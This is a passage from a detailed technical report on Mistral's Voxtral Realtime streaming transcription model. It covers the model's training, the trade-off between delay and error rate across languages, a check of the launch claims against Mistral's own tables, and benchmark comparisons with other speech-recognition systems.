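### Two phases of training

Mistral started with a trained decoder and gave the encoder and adapter random weights. The decoder came from the base version of Ministral 3B, before Mistral tuned it to follow instructions. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral made this model from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 by removing its less important parts, then training what remained to imitate the original's token probabilities. Mistral repeated this to get models of 14, 8 and finally 3 billion parameters.

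At first, then, the encoder's output was meaningless. Had Mistral trained everything together from the start, the decoder would have adjusted to this noise and might have lost some of its knowledge of language. Mistral therefore divided the training into two phases:

| | Encoder warm-up | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 5% | 95% |
| Parts that change | Encoder and adapter | Whole model |
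| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00006 |

The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was almost seven times lower in the second phase. This also limited how quickly the decoder changed from its original state.

Takagi and colleagues were similarly cautious, even though their encoder was already trained. They spent the first 5% of training mainly on the adapter and included the encoder for the next 5%. They then adapted the decoder by training a small set of additional weights, leaving its original weights unchanged.

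Mistral used 370 hours of audio in each batch, the set of examples for one adjustment to the model. That is 16.65 million frames, each with its own target. Takagi and colleagues used 128 recordings per batch, or about 26 minutes of audio when training on English audiobooks.

### How the decoder came to ignore the audio

During development, Mistral's researchers found that the model relied more and more on the text it had already written and less on the audio. A transcription model that does this can still write fluently, but its text may have little to do with what the speaker said.

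The problem began with the logits, the raw scores the decoder gives to the tokens in its vocabulary. These scores kept growing throughout training. To calculate a token's score, the decoder combines its current state with a list of 3,072 numbers for that token, and larger numbers can produce larger scores. In Ministral 3B, the same list is also the token's embedding when the token is fed back into the decoder at the next step. This arrangement, which Mistral calls tied embeddings, saves about 400 million parameters. Of the three Ministral 3 models, only the smallest uses it.

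As the scores grew, the text embeddings grew too, while the audio embeddings shrank. The decoder receives the sum of the two at each step, so the audio had less and less effect on the decoder's input. If the text embedding is 50 times as large as the audio embedding, for instance, even a big change in the sound barely alters the sum.

The normal loss doesn't prevent this kind of growth, because it depends on probabilities rather than on the scores themselves. The decoder converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

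probability of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of exp(score) over all tokens.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, and so the same loss, although Z is about 22,000 times as large.

Mistral solved the problem with z-loss, an extra penalty that grows as the logarithm of Z moves away from zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, gives a common form:

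z-loss = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, log Z is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006. For scores of 12, 11 and 10, log Z is 12.4 and the penalty is 0.015. The penalty is small, but it is the only part of the loss that differs between the two cases, so over many updates it pulls the scores down. Log Z is never smaller than the highest score, so no score can rise far above zero without a penalty. According to Mistral, the text and audio embeddings then settled at stable sizes.

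*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) traces z-loss to Google's Mesh TensorFlow software in 2018 and its language model PaLM, where it was used to keep training stable. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced a related failure in small models, whose scores became extremely negative towards the end of training. Z-loss fixed this at every size tested, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, also helped in the larger models. Mistral adds that unstable scores can make a model ignore the audio, a problem specific to models that sum audio and text.

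Mistral cites both PaLM and *The Z-loss* (de Brébisson, 2016) for z-loss, but the two papers use the name for different things. Mistral's description matches the penalty in PaLM, while *The Z-loss* proposes a replacement for the softmax loss. Mistral doesn't give the strength of its penalty or compare error rates with and without it, so the evidence that the penalty fixed the problem is Mistral's own account of how the embeddings behaved.

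### Silence before the first word

Mistral's third published comparison concerned left-padding, the silence that the software adds before a recording. Unlike the tests of grouping and Ada RMS-Norm, it didn't involve training the model again. The researchers took the finished model, set the delay to 480 milliseconds and varied the number of silent frames. These are the average error rates:

| Test recordings | No silence | 16 frames | 32 frames |
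|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 9.10% | 8.53% | 8.47% |
| Long English | 10.98% | 7.93% | 7.73% |
| FLEURS | 9.06% | 8.87% | 8.72% |
| Common Voice | 16.03% | 15.12% | 15.24% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 16 frames. The next 16 made the result slightly worse on Common Voice, Mozilla's multilingual collection of sentences read by volunteers. Mistral used 32 frames for its main published results.

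The error rate fell by 30% on the long recordings, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three groups. If the silence helped only with the opening words, the long recordings should have gained the least, because the opening is a smaller part of them. The silence must therefore affect the transcript well after the start. This fits Mistral's untested idea that the silent positions act as attention sinks.

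If that idea is correct, the benefit might fade after about 11 minutes, when the silent positions leave the decoder's window. We can't tell from Mistral's averages whether it does, because most of its long recordings lasted ten minutes or less.

### What Mistral hasn't disclosed

Mistral doesn't disclose the sources of its training data, the total hours of audio, the share of each language, or whether people or machines wrote the transcripts. Readers can't calculate the total hours from the batch size either, because Mistral doesn't give the number of updates. Every 10,000 updates would use 3.7 million hours of audio, but that could include repeated recordings.

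Kyutai was much more open about its English model. Zeghidour and colleagues report training it first on 2.5 million hours of publicly available English and French audio transcribed by Whisper, then on 24,000 hours from public datasets with reference transcripts. They also report 1.6 million updates in the first stage and the use of 48 H100 graphics cards.

Kyutai's results also show that a model trained on machine transcripts can become more accurate than the system that produced them. After training on Whisper's transcripts alone, Kyutai's model had an average WER of 7.1% on English test sets, compared with 8.1% for the Whisper model that produced the transcripts. Later training on reference transcripts lowered the WER of Kyutai's model to 6.4%. If Mistral also relied on machine transcripts, Voxtral Realtime could have surpassed the system that wrote them too.

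Without a list of sources, outsiders can't check whether the training data included recordings from Mistral's tests. Any overlap would make the model look more accurate than it is on new speech. Outsiders also can't repeat the training from scratch. *Look Less, Hear Better* used about 175,000 hours of English from twelve named public collections, but it started from Mistral's finished weights and left the encoder unchanged. It confirms that the targets and random delays work for further training of the decoder. No one outside Mistral has shown how much audio it takes to train the encoder from scratch.

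## How many errors does a shorter delay cost?

Averaged over its 13 languages, Voxtral Realtime makes about 9 errors per 100 words at the 480-millisecond delay Mistral recommends. It makes almost 13 at 160 milliseconds and fewer than 7 at 2.4 seconds. The number of errors a short delay adds varies a lot between languages. Users always wait longer than the delay they set.

### The average on FLEURS

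Those figures come from the multilingual benchmark FLEURS. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (*FLEURS*, 2022) built it from 2,009 English Wikipedia sentences and their human translations into 101 other languages. They asked three native speakers of each language to read every sentence aloud, and other workers discarded recordings that didn't match the text. The test portion uses 350 of the sentences and averages a little under three hours of speech per language.

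FLEURS uses the same sentences in every language, so no language has easier subject matter than another. But its speakers read from a page, and people reading aloud rarely hesitate, interrupt each other or restart a sentence. FLEURS is therefore better for comparing delays than for predicting how many errors a meeting transcript will contain.

Mistral published these averages in the model card. The last row is the batch model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2.

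| Delay | Average error rate | Gap to the batch model | Gain per extra 80 ms since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 12.60% | 6.7 points | |
| 240 ms | 10.80% | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 480 ms | 8.72% | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 960 ms | 7.70% | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 2,400 ms | 6.73% | 0.8 points | 0.05 points |
| Batch model | 5.90% | | |

Each language has equal weight in the average, whether its rate counts words or characters.

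The last column shows why Mistral calls 480 milliseconds the "sweet spot". Each extra frame of delay removes a good number of errors up to that point, but beyond it the user has to wait another half second to lower the error rate by one point. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the same general pattern in a different system, for Chinese and English.

Mistral advertised a delay of under 200 milliseconds in its launch announcement, but only two settings, 80 and 160 milliseconds, are that short. At 160 milliseconds, the model makes more than twice as many errors as the batch model, the worst of the five published results. The technical report omits this result because its tables start at 240 milliseconds. The model card gives the lowest delay as 240 milliseconds in its introduction but 80 in its list of features.

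Neither document gives an error rate for a delay of 80 milliseconds, but *Look Less, Hear Better* gives one for English. Averaged over eight test sets, the WER of Mistral's unmodified model was 12.67% at 80 milliseconds, 9.57% at 240, 8.31% at 480 and 7.77% at 960. These numbers can be compared with each other but not with Mistral's, because the scoring rules differed. Cutting the delay from 480 to 80 milliseconds raised the error rate by about half.

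### Some languages lose far more than others

These are Mistral's FLEURS results for seven of the 13 languages, with character error rates for Japanese and Chinese.

| Language | 160 ms | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | Batch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.46% | 5.91% | 4.90% | 4.34% | 4.05% | 3.32% |
| Spanish | 5.34% | 4.59% | 3.31% | 2.98% | 2.71% | 2.63% |
| Arabic | 24.33% | 23.95% | 22.53% | 20.32% | 14.71% | 13.54% |
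| Hindi | 15.28% | 14.26% | 12.88% | 11.82% | 10.73% | 10.33% |
| Japanese | 19.17% | 15.17% | 9.59% | 6.80% | 5.50% | 4.14% |
| Korean | 19.81% | 17.56% | 15.74% | 14.90% | 14.30% | 12.29% |
| Chinese | 17.67% | 13.84% | 10.45% | 8.99% | 8.48% | 7.30% |

Because the units differ, it makes more sense to compare each language with itself than with the others.

A short delay raises the error rate most sharply for Japanese. The Japanese error rate at 160 milliseconds is 3.5 times the rate at 2.4 seconds, compared with 2.1 times for Chinese, 1.6 times for English and 1.4 times for Korean and Hindi. Someone transcribing Japanese has a good reason to choose 960 milliseconds over 480, while for Spanish the longer delay would lower the error rate by only a third of a percentage point.

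Mistral doesn't explain these differences, but one possible reason is homophones, words that sound alike. The Japanese word *kōen* can mean a park, a lecture or a stage performance, and each meaning has its own characters. Often only the words that follow show which characters to write. Conneau and colleagues mention the many homophones in Chinese, Japanese and Korean as a difficulty for speech recognition. Korean seems to be an exception, but its alphabet spells most homophones the same way, so a system can write the right word without identifying the intended meaning.

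Homophones can't be the whole explanation, though. *X2Streaming-ASR*, whose model builds on Voxtral Realtime, reports that the character error rate in its Mandarin test with forced waits was 7.46% with no wait after each character, 3.48% with 80 milliseconds and 2.01% with 240. A syllable usually lasts longer than 80 milliseconds, so the first improvement can't come from knowing the next word. The model probably needs a little more sound to identify the character that has just ended. It wasn't trained with forced waits, which may exaggerate the effect.

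The way the delay is measured may also be a problem in Japanese and Chinese. The delay runs from the end of a word, and Mistral hasn't disclosed how it divided these languages into words for training. If it measured from the end of each character instead, the model would sometimes have to start writing a word before the speaker had finished it.

The strangest result is for Arabic, where the error rate falls by only 4 points as the delay rises from 160 to 960 milliseconds, then by another 5.6 points as it rises to 2,400. Without Arabic, the 13-language average would improve by 0.6 points between 960 and 2,400 milliseconds instead of 1.0. Words may often have been timestamped too early in the Arabic training data, which only a long delay would make up for. But this is a guess, and the pattern doesn't appear in Mistral's other Arabic test.

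### Two launch claims against Mistral's own tables

In the announcement, Mistral said that Voxtral Realtime "stays within 1-2% word error rate" at 480 milliseconds and "matches" the batch model at 2.4 seconds. The natural reading of the first claim is that the gap to the batch model is one to two percentage points. (If Mistral had meant 1–2% more errors, the claim would be much further off, since the model makes 48% more.) The FLEURS gaps, calculated from the tables in *Voxtral Realtime*, are:

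| Language | Gap at 480 ms, in points | Gap at 2,400 ms, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Russian | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Portuguese | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| English | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| French | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dutch | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Korean | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 0.8 |

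The first claim is false for eight of the 13 languages, although French misses by very little. It is also false for the average, even without Arabic, because the other 12 languages have an average gap of 2.3 points.

Mistral may have meant a smaller group of languages. Elsewhere in the announcement, it says the batch model's error rate on FLEURS is about 4%, and a chart caption mentions the "top-10 languages" without naming them. The batch model's ten best languages average 4.05%, which matches the 4% figure. On those ten, Voxtral Realtime averages 6.2% at 480 milliseconds, so the gap would still be 2.2 points.

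The claim that Voxtral Realtime "matches" the batch model at a 2.4-second delay is closer to the truth. Their error rates are almost equal in Spanish and Italian, and differ by about a percentage point or less in most other languages. But the batch model has a lower error rate in all 13 languages, and Voxtral Realtime makes 14% more errors on average. The technical report's wording, "within 1%", is more careful, and is correct if it means percentage points.

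Both claims hold up better on English recordings outside FLEURS. Mistral averaged ten sets of short recordings and four sets of long ones:

| Delay | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ms | 9.95% | 9.29% |
| 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% |
| 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% |
| 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.93% |
| Batch model | 7.27% | 7.11% |

At 480 milliseconds, the gap is 1.2 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. On long recordings, the gap disappears at 960 milliseconds, and Voxtral Realtime is slightly ahead at 2.4 seconds. A customer who needs only English could fairly call this near-offline accuracy.

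The average for short English hides one weak spot, CHiME-4, a set of speech recorded in noisy places. At 480 milliseconds, the model's WER on it was 15.00%, compared with 10.42% for the batch model. On Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, the rates were 11.90% and 11.54%. At 2.4 seconds, the gap on CHiME-4 fell to 1.8 points. The sound after a word may help more in noisy recordings because the word itself is harder to make out.

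Differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much in any of these tables. On SPGISpeech, a set of financial recordings, the WER rose from 1.96% to 2.36% when the delay doubled from 480 to 960 milliseconds, and there is no obvious reason why more audio should have increased errors. The model card and the technical report also give slightly different WERs for long TED talks at 480 milliseconds, 3.17% and 2.94% respectively.

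### Common Voice

Mistral's other multilingual test, Common Voice, is much less favourable to short delays. These are the results for the same seven languages and the average:

| Language | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | Batch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.63% | 15.18% | 12.49% | 10.51% | 8.61% |
| Spanish | 9.05% | 6.05% | 5.12% | 4.56% | 3.93% |
| Arabic | 55.10% | 48.64% | 48.68% | 50.35% | 46.06% |
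| Hindi | 20.05% | 17.22% | 15.04% | 13.19% | 10.26% |
| Japanese | 27.25% | 20.87% | 16.77% | 15.45% | 12.87% |
| Korean | 33.47% | 31.37% | 27.24% | 25.26% | 20.29% |
| Chinese | 43.93% | 32.92% | 21.51% | 17.00% | 9.04% |
| Average without Arabic | 19.22% | 15.24% | 11.99% | 10.47% | 8.07% |

At the recommended delay, Voxtral Realtime's error rate is on average 7.2 points higher than the batch model's, and the gap is at least 2 points in all 13 languages. Of the languages in the average, Spanish has the smallest gap, at 2.1 points. In Chinese, Voxtral Realtime's character error rate is about 33%, compared with 9% for the batch model. Even at a delay of 2.4 seconds, it doesn't match the batch model in Chinese, where the gap is 8 points, or Korean, where it is 5.

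Common Voice sentences tend to be short, so the decoder has little earlier text to help it, and volunteers record them on whatever microphone they own. Either could make the sound after each word more important. Mistral didn't test these explanations, but the Common Voice results are probably a better guide than the FLEURS ones for brief utterances from varied devices, such as spoken commands to a phone app.

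Mistral left Arabic out of the average "for fairness", because every model it tested had an error rate above 45% in Arabic. Including it would raise Voxtral Realtime's average error rate at 480 milliseconds from 15.2% to 17.8% and the batch model's from 8.1% to 11.0%, so the gap between them would shrink slightly.

When every system does this badly, a likely cause is the test itself. Arabic writers can mark short vowels but usually don't. If the reference text has these marks and the transcripts don't, the scoring program may count correct words as errors unless it removes the marks first. This would fit the batch model's 13.54% error rate on Arabic in FLEURS. It would also help explain why waiting beyond 480 milliseconds brought no improvement, since more audio can't fix a spelling mismatch. Until someone examines the errors, the Arabic figures from Common Voice are a poor guide to how usable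 the transcripts are.

### The delay is not the whole wait

Mistral also promised voice agents a transcription latency of under 200 milliseconds. But as in the plumber example, the rest of the frame and the [W] add to the delay setting. Even if computation is instant, the wait is 240 to 320 milliseconds with the delay set to 160, and 160 to 240 milliseconds with it set to 80. So only the 80-millisecond setting can produce a word in under 200 milliseconds, and only some of the time.

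Measured waits are longer still. For each recording, *Look Less, Hear Better* averages the time from the end of a word to its last piece of text, as counted in audio received. These are the results for the unmodified model on English:

| Delay setting | Wait in the median recording | Wait exceeded in 5% of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.77 s | 1.32 s |
| 240 ms | 0.93 s | 1.23 s |
| 480 ms | 1.17 s | 1.41 s |
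| 960 ms | 1.65 s | 1.87 s |

Lowering the delay setting from 480 to 80 milliseconds, a five-sixths reduction, shortens the typical wait by only about a third. The slowest recordings took longer at 80 milliseconds than at 240.

The median wait is 0.69 seconds longer than the setting in all four rows. Rounding up to a full frame, writing [W] and writing words in several pieces might account for 0.2 seconds of this. The paper attributes the rest to decoder hesitation and the need for later tokens, but it would be odd if those added the same amount at every setting. A version of the model trained on word timings from the same program used in the test was also late by a constant 0.67 seconds, so some of the extra half second may come from how the test counted frames. The differences between settings are more reliable than the absolute waits.

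None of this includes computation. Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, give a simple estimate for systems that process audio in chunks:

effective latency ≈ delay + chunk length ÷ processing speed,

where a speed of 2 means that the system processes two seconds of audio per second. For one 80-millisecond frame at that speed, computation adds 40 milliseconds. At speeds below 1, the system can't keep up, and the wait grows for as long as the person talks. A guide to running the model with vLLM, a program for serving language models, overlooks all these additions. In vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602*, the 480-millisecond setting has become an "end-to-end delay" of less than 500 milliseconds.

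The software that sends the audio can add even more delay. One sample program in *Realtime*, a page of Mistral AI's API documentation, collects 480 milliseconds of microphone sound before sending it, so a word that ends near the beginning of a block waits almost half a second on the user's computer before the model receives it. Another program on the same page sends 10-millisecond blocks, which nearly eliminates this wait. Mistral AI's newer documentation uses 100-millisecond blocks, but for the live model of the Voxtral 3 generation, to which the error rates above don't apply.

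The API page also describes dual delay, a way to reduce the trade-off. The program sends the same audio to two streams, one set to a delay of 240 milliseconds and the other to 2,400. It shows the fast stream's latest words in yellow and replaces them with the slow stream's version about two seconds later. Going by the FLEURS averages, readers would first see text with an error rate of 10.8% and end up with text at 6.7%. Running two streams doubles the processing, and words can change after they appear, which doesn't happen with a single stream of Voxtral Realtime.

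## How accurate is it beside other speech recognition systems?

In February 2026, Voxtral Realtime was more accurate than the other open models for live transcription that Mistral tested at similar delays. At the recommended delay of 480 milliseconds, it made about as many errors as Whisper in English, but more in nearly every other language. By November, newer open models had overtaken it in English and Chinese, though it still compared well in several European languages.

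### Mistral's comparison at launch

*Voxtral Realtime* compares the model with one offline model, Whisper, and five systems that transcribe live audio. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime are paid services. NVIDIA's Nemotron Streaming and Kyutai's two DSM models have open weights.

These are the average error rates of February 2026. The Common Voice column leaves out Arabic.

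| System | Type | Delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Offline | | 8.39% | 7.97% | 8.23% | 14.25% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Live API | Not given | 7.93% | 7.97% | 7.95% | 12.85% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | Live API | Not given | 7.33% | 7.43% | 8.34% | 20.85% |
| Kyutai DSM 1B | Live, open | 500 ms | 12.26% | 13.83% | | |
| Kyutai DSM 2.6B | Live, open | 2,500 ms | 8.11% | 7.72% | | |
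| Nemotron Streaming | Live, open | 560 ms | 9.59% | 14.29% | | |
| Voxtral Realtime | Live, open | 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |

Kyutai's and NVIDIA's models have no multilingual averages because they cover only English, or English and French.

Mistral omitted the delays of the two APIs because each service defines delay differently and the delay depends on the audio. The table therefore can't show which system is more accurate at a given delay. Scribe's delay may have been shorter than Voxtral's, or much longer, when it scored 8.34% on FLEURS to Voxtral's 8.72%.

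Results also varied by language. On FLEURS, Scribe had a lower error rate than Voxtral Realtime at a 480-millisecond delay in 10 of the 13 languages. Their averages are close mainly because Scribe's error rate in Chinese was 16.82%, against Voxtral's 10.45%. GPT-4o mini Transcribe had a lower error rate than Voxtral in eight languages. At a delay of 960 milliseconds, Voxtral did better than both APIs on FLEURS overall and on long English recordings. On short English recordings, Scribe did better than Voxtral at every delay.

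Voxtral's large lead over Scribe on Common Voice deserves little weight. Scribe's error rate in Spanish was 3.23% on FLEURS but 15.93% on Common Voice, while Whisper's rose only from 2.81% to 5.66%, so the recordings alone can't explain Scribe's jump. Scribe may have misidentified the language of some of these short clips. Such mistakes can substantially increase the error rate. In Mistral's later tests for the Voxtral 3 launch, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had an error rate of 6.1% when it had to detect the language and 4.5% when the language was specified. The February report doesn't state for which systems Mistral specified the language.

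### "On par with Whisper"

In its summary of the technical report, Mistral describes Voxtral Realtime at a 480-millisecond delay as "on par with Whisper". Their average error rates on the FLEURS benchmark are close, at 8.72% for Voxtral and 8.23% for Whisper, but Whisper had the lower rate in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Hindi, where Whisper's rate was 28.87% and Voxtral's was 12.88%. That one result raises Whisper's average by 1.7 points.

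| FLEURS | Whisper | Voxtral, 480 ms | Voxtral, 960 ms | Voxtral, 2,400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all 13 languages | 8.2% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Average without Hindi | 6.5% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Languages in which Voxtral beats Whisper | | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Without Hindi, Voxtral Realtime makes 29% more errors than Whisper at the recommended delay. Mistral also claims that the model surpasses Whisper at a delay of 960 milliseconds, but that too is true only when Hindi is included. Across the other 12 languages, Voxtral doesn't match Whisper until the delay reaches 2.4 seconds.

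GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 8.39% on the same Hindi recordings and Scribe had 12.62%, so Whisper's result doesn't show that the recordings were unusually hard. Whisper also did badly in Hindi on Common Voice, with an error rate of 46.75%. Anyone transcribing Hindi has good reason to prefer Voxtral, but that reason doesn't apply to Dutch or Portuguese.

The Common Voice results are similar. Excluding Hindi as well as Arabic, Whisper's average is 11.3% and Voxtral's is 15.1% at 480 milliseconds. Whisper's average would be even lower without its English result, which is oddly high at 22.91%, compared with 4.00% on FLEURS.

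In English, it is fair to call Voxtral "on par" with Whisper. Each model had the lower error rate on five of Mistral's ten sets of short recordings, and their averages differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. On long recordings, Voxtral's error rate was slightly lower, at 7.73% against Whisper's 7.97%, and it did better on three of the four sets. This is impressive for a live model, because Whisper had the whole recording to work from.

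Whisper's clearest advantage in English is on recordings with background noise. On CHiME-4, a set recorded in noisy places, its WER was 10.88%, compared with 15.00% for Voxtral at 480 milliseconds and 12.18% at 2.4 seconds. Both APIs were below 12%. The other open live models did worse than Voxtral, with Nemotron at 18.64%, Kyutai's larger model at 16.75% and its smaller one at 28.84%.

### The open live models of early 2026

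Voxtral Realtime's lead over Kyutai's smaller model looks larger than it is, because Kyutai measures delay from the start of a word and Mistral measures it from the end. A fairer comparison uses Voxtral at a delay of 240 milliseconds. Voxtral still leads at that setting, with a WER of 9.95% on short English recordings and 9.29% on long ones, compared with 12.26% and 13.83% for Kyutai's model. This may be partly because Voxtral has more than four times as many parameters.

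Kyutai's larger model comes closer to Voxtral's accuracy. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, it had a word error rate of 8.11% on short recordings and 7.72% on long ones, compared with 7.72% and 6.93% for Voxtral at 2.4 seconds.

Against Nemotron, the biggest difference is on long recordings. Mistral tested both models on Earnings-22, a collection of company earnings calls, in two forms:

| Earnings-22 | Short clips | Ten-minute pieces |
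|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Streaming, 560 ms | 12.48% | 23.53% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms | 11.71% | 12.46% |

Nemotron's error rate almost doubled on the longer pieces of audio, while Voxtral's barely changed. Mistral ran both models, and NVIDIA might have configured Nemotron differently. Still, the result suggests that Voxtral loses little accuracy over ten minutes, which matters for captioning meetings.

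On short recordings, whether Voxtral or Nemotron is more accurate depends on the test. Mistral's ten test sets include two of telephone calls and one of speech in noisy places. On those three, Voxtral's error rate averaged 13.5% and Nemotron's 16.6%. On the other seven, the two were nearly tied, at 6.3% for Voxtral and 6.6% for Nemotron. Nemotron did better on Common Voice in English, with 12.33% against Voxtral's 15.18%.

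### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* ranks open and commercial systems by average word error rate (WER). Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Voxtral Realtime in October 2026 with a leaderboard average of 7.7%, in 40th place out of 52. Codesota marks none of its nine entries for the model as verified, but they are plausible because most are close to Mistral's own results at a 480-millisecond delay. On Earnings-22, for example, Codesota lists 11.8% and Mistral reports 11.71%.

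Voxtral Realtime's rank of 40th is better than it sounds because the ranking mixes live systems with offline ones. The average also leaves out long recordings, one of the model's strengths. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the paper accompanying the leaderboard, puts these in a separate category because splitting them up can affect the quality of the transcript.

Comparing live models with each other is more useful. *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-Speech-0.6B with an error rate of 7.16% on the leaderboard's test sets, at a delay of 1.12 seconds. This appears to be the model Mistral calls Nemotron Streaming, since the scores on several sets are nearly identical. Banfic and colleagues measured 7.28% at a delay of 0.56 seconds, only 3% more errors than the same model made offline. So a model with about a seventh of Voxtral's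 parameters has an error rate half a percentage point lower, whereas Mistral found Voxtral more accurate.

Voxtral's errors on recorded meetings can account for the whole gap. Codesota gives its WER on AMI, a set of recorded meetings, as 17.1%, while none of the eight scores behind Nemotron's 7.16% average is above 12.5%. A difference of at least 4.6 points on one of eight sets moves the average by more than half a point. Mistral's tests don't include AMI, and Codesota's list of leaderboard results doesn't include telephone calls or noisy recordings, where Voxtral did better.

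Small differences on public test sets may also arise because some models have memorised parts of the tests. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), from the voice technology company Hume AI, checked 11 models from the leaderboard for signs of this. In one check, the researchers silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether models still wrote the missing words. In another, they used recordings whose official transcripts were wrong to see whether models reproduced the mistakes. When a synthetic voice read the correct text instead, those mistakes largely disappeared. Most of the 11 models failed at least one check, including several near the top of the ranking.

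A high score on a public test set can't establish how accurate Voxtral is compared with other systems, whether Mistral or an outsider reports it. Tests on new recordings and tests by people with no stake in the result are better evidence, but neither is easy to find.

### An outside test at 160 milliseconds

The broadest outside test of Voxtral Realtime comes from a competitor, the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's live model and compares it with other systems on eight English and five Chinese test sets. The English recordings include meetings, earnings calls with a range of accents, and long speeches from real interpreting assignments.

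Their model, R2T2, starts from Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open offline model from Alibaba's Qwen team. To create its training targets, the researchers ran the offline model on longer and longer openings of each recording. For example, it might first write "we need for", and later "we need four chairs". The final transcript begins with "we need", so those words are safe to output early, as long as the model produced exactly that text at some point. Where the next word is still uncertain, the target is a special symbol meaning "wait". So R2T2 has no fixed delay and learns to wait for as long as the text is likely to change.

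These averages come from the error rates that Huang and colleagues published for each test set:

| System | Setting | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Offline | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Live, 2 s, can revise recent text | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| R2T2, quality mode | Live, 160 ms | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| AssemblyAI's API | Live, lowest latency | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| X-ASR | Live, 160 ms | 9.1% | 8.8% |
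| Nemotron 3.5 | Live, 160 ms | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Voxtral Realtime | Live, 160 ms | 10.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Live, 160 ms | 22.1% | 19.3% |

X-ASR is another open model, and Nemotron 3.5 is a newer, multilingual version of NVIDIA's.

Voxtral's English results are mixed. On the accented earnings calls, its word error rate was 12.1%, well below Nemotron 3.5's 17.2% and X-ASR's 16.0%. On meetings, its rate was 17.6%, about the same as Nemotron's and close to Codesota's figure. It did worst on the long interpreting recordings, with 18.1% against Nemotron's 10.7%.

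Voxtral was far behind in Chinese. On one set of meetings, its character error rate was 66.5%, which makes the transcript useless, while Nemotron's was 20.2%. Without that set, Voxtral would still average 24.9%. Yet its rate on long Chinese speeches was 9.9%, slightly lower than Nemotron's, so recording length doesn't explain the failures. Mistral's Common Voice results also show high error rates in Chinese at short delays.

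The test puts Voxtral at a disadvantage by running it at a delay of 160 milliseconds instead of the 480 Mistral recommends. On FLEURS, the longer delay removes 24% of Voxtral's errors in English and 41% in Chinese. If it did the same here, Voxtral's average error rates would be roughly 8% in English and 20% in Chinese. It would then be ahead of X-ASR and Nemotron 3.5 in English, but still well behind R2T2 in both languages.

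The 160-millisecond setting also means something different for each system. For Voxtral, it is the wait after a word ends, while for R2T2 it is how often the model receives new audio, and the model may then wait much longer. *X2Streaming-ASR* measured an average wait in English of about 0.5 seconds for R2T2's quality mode and almost 0.6 seconds for X-ASR. R2T2's lead doesn't come from the extra waiting, because Huang and colleagues measured average error rates of 6.3% in English and 6.6% in Chinese for its faster mode, which waits about 0.2 seconds.

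Huang and colleagues' results also call for caution because they were testing their own product and, as they acknowledge, the Qwen model may have seen some of the test sets during its original training. Comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers, because scoring can differ. X-ASR had the same error rates on both parts of LibriSpeech, a set of audiobooks, in Huang and colleagues' paper and in *X2Streaming-ASR*. But on VoxPopuli, a set of speeches from the European Parliament, its error rate was 5.7% in one paper and 11.3% in the other. The two teams probably used different reference transcripts, and Hume AI also found wrong transcripts in VoxPopuli.

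### Where it stands in other languages

Voxtral Realtime does better outside English and Chinese. Huang and colleagues also tested R2T2 and Qwen3-ASR on FLEURS in other languages, and seven of these can be compared with Mistral's results. Korean can't be compared because one team counted characters and the other counted words. The first two columns cover short waits, and the last two cover waits of about two seconds.

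| FLEURS | R2T2, quality mode | Voxtral, 480 ms | Qwen3-ASR, live, 2 s | Voxtral, 2,400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.52% | 22.53% | 11.32% | 14.71% |
| French | 6.35% | 6.42% | 5.67% | 5.23% |
| German | 8.05% | 6.19% | 10.77% | 4.15% |
| Japanese | 8.66% | 9.59% | 7.23% | 5.50% |
| Portuguese | 6.76% | 5.03% | 5.02% | 3.93% |
| Russian | 8.26% | 6.02% | 6.95% | 5.41% |
| Spanish | 3.97% | 3.31% | 3.55% | 2.71% |

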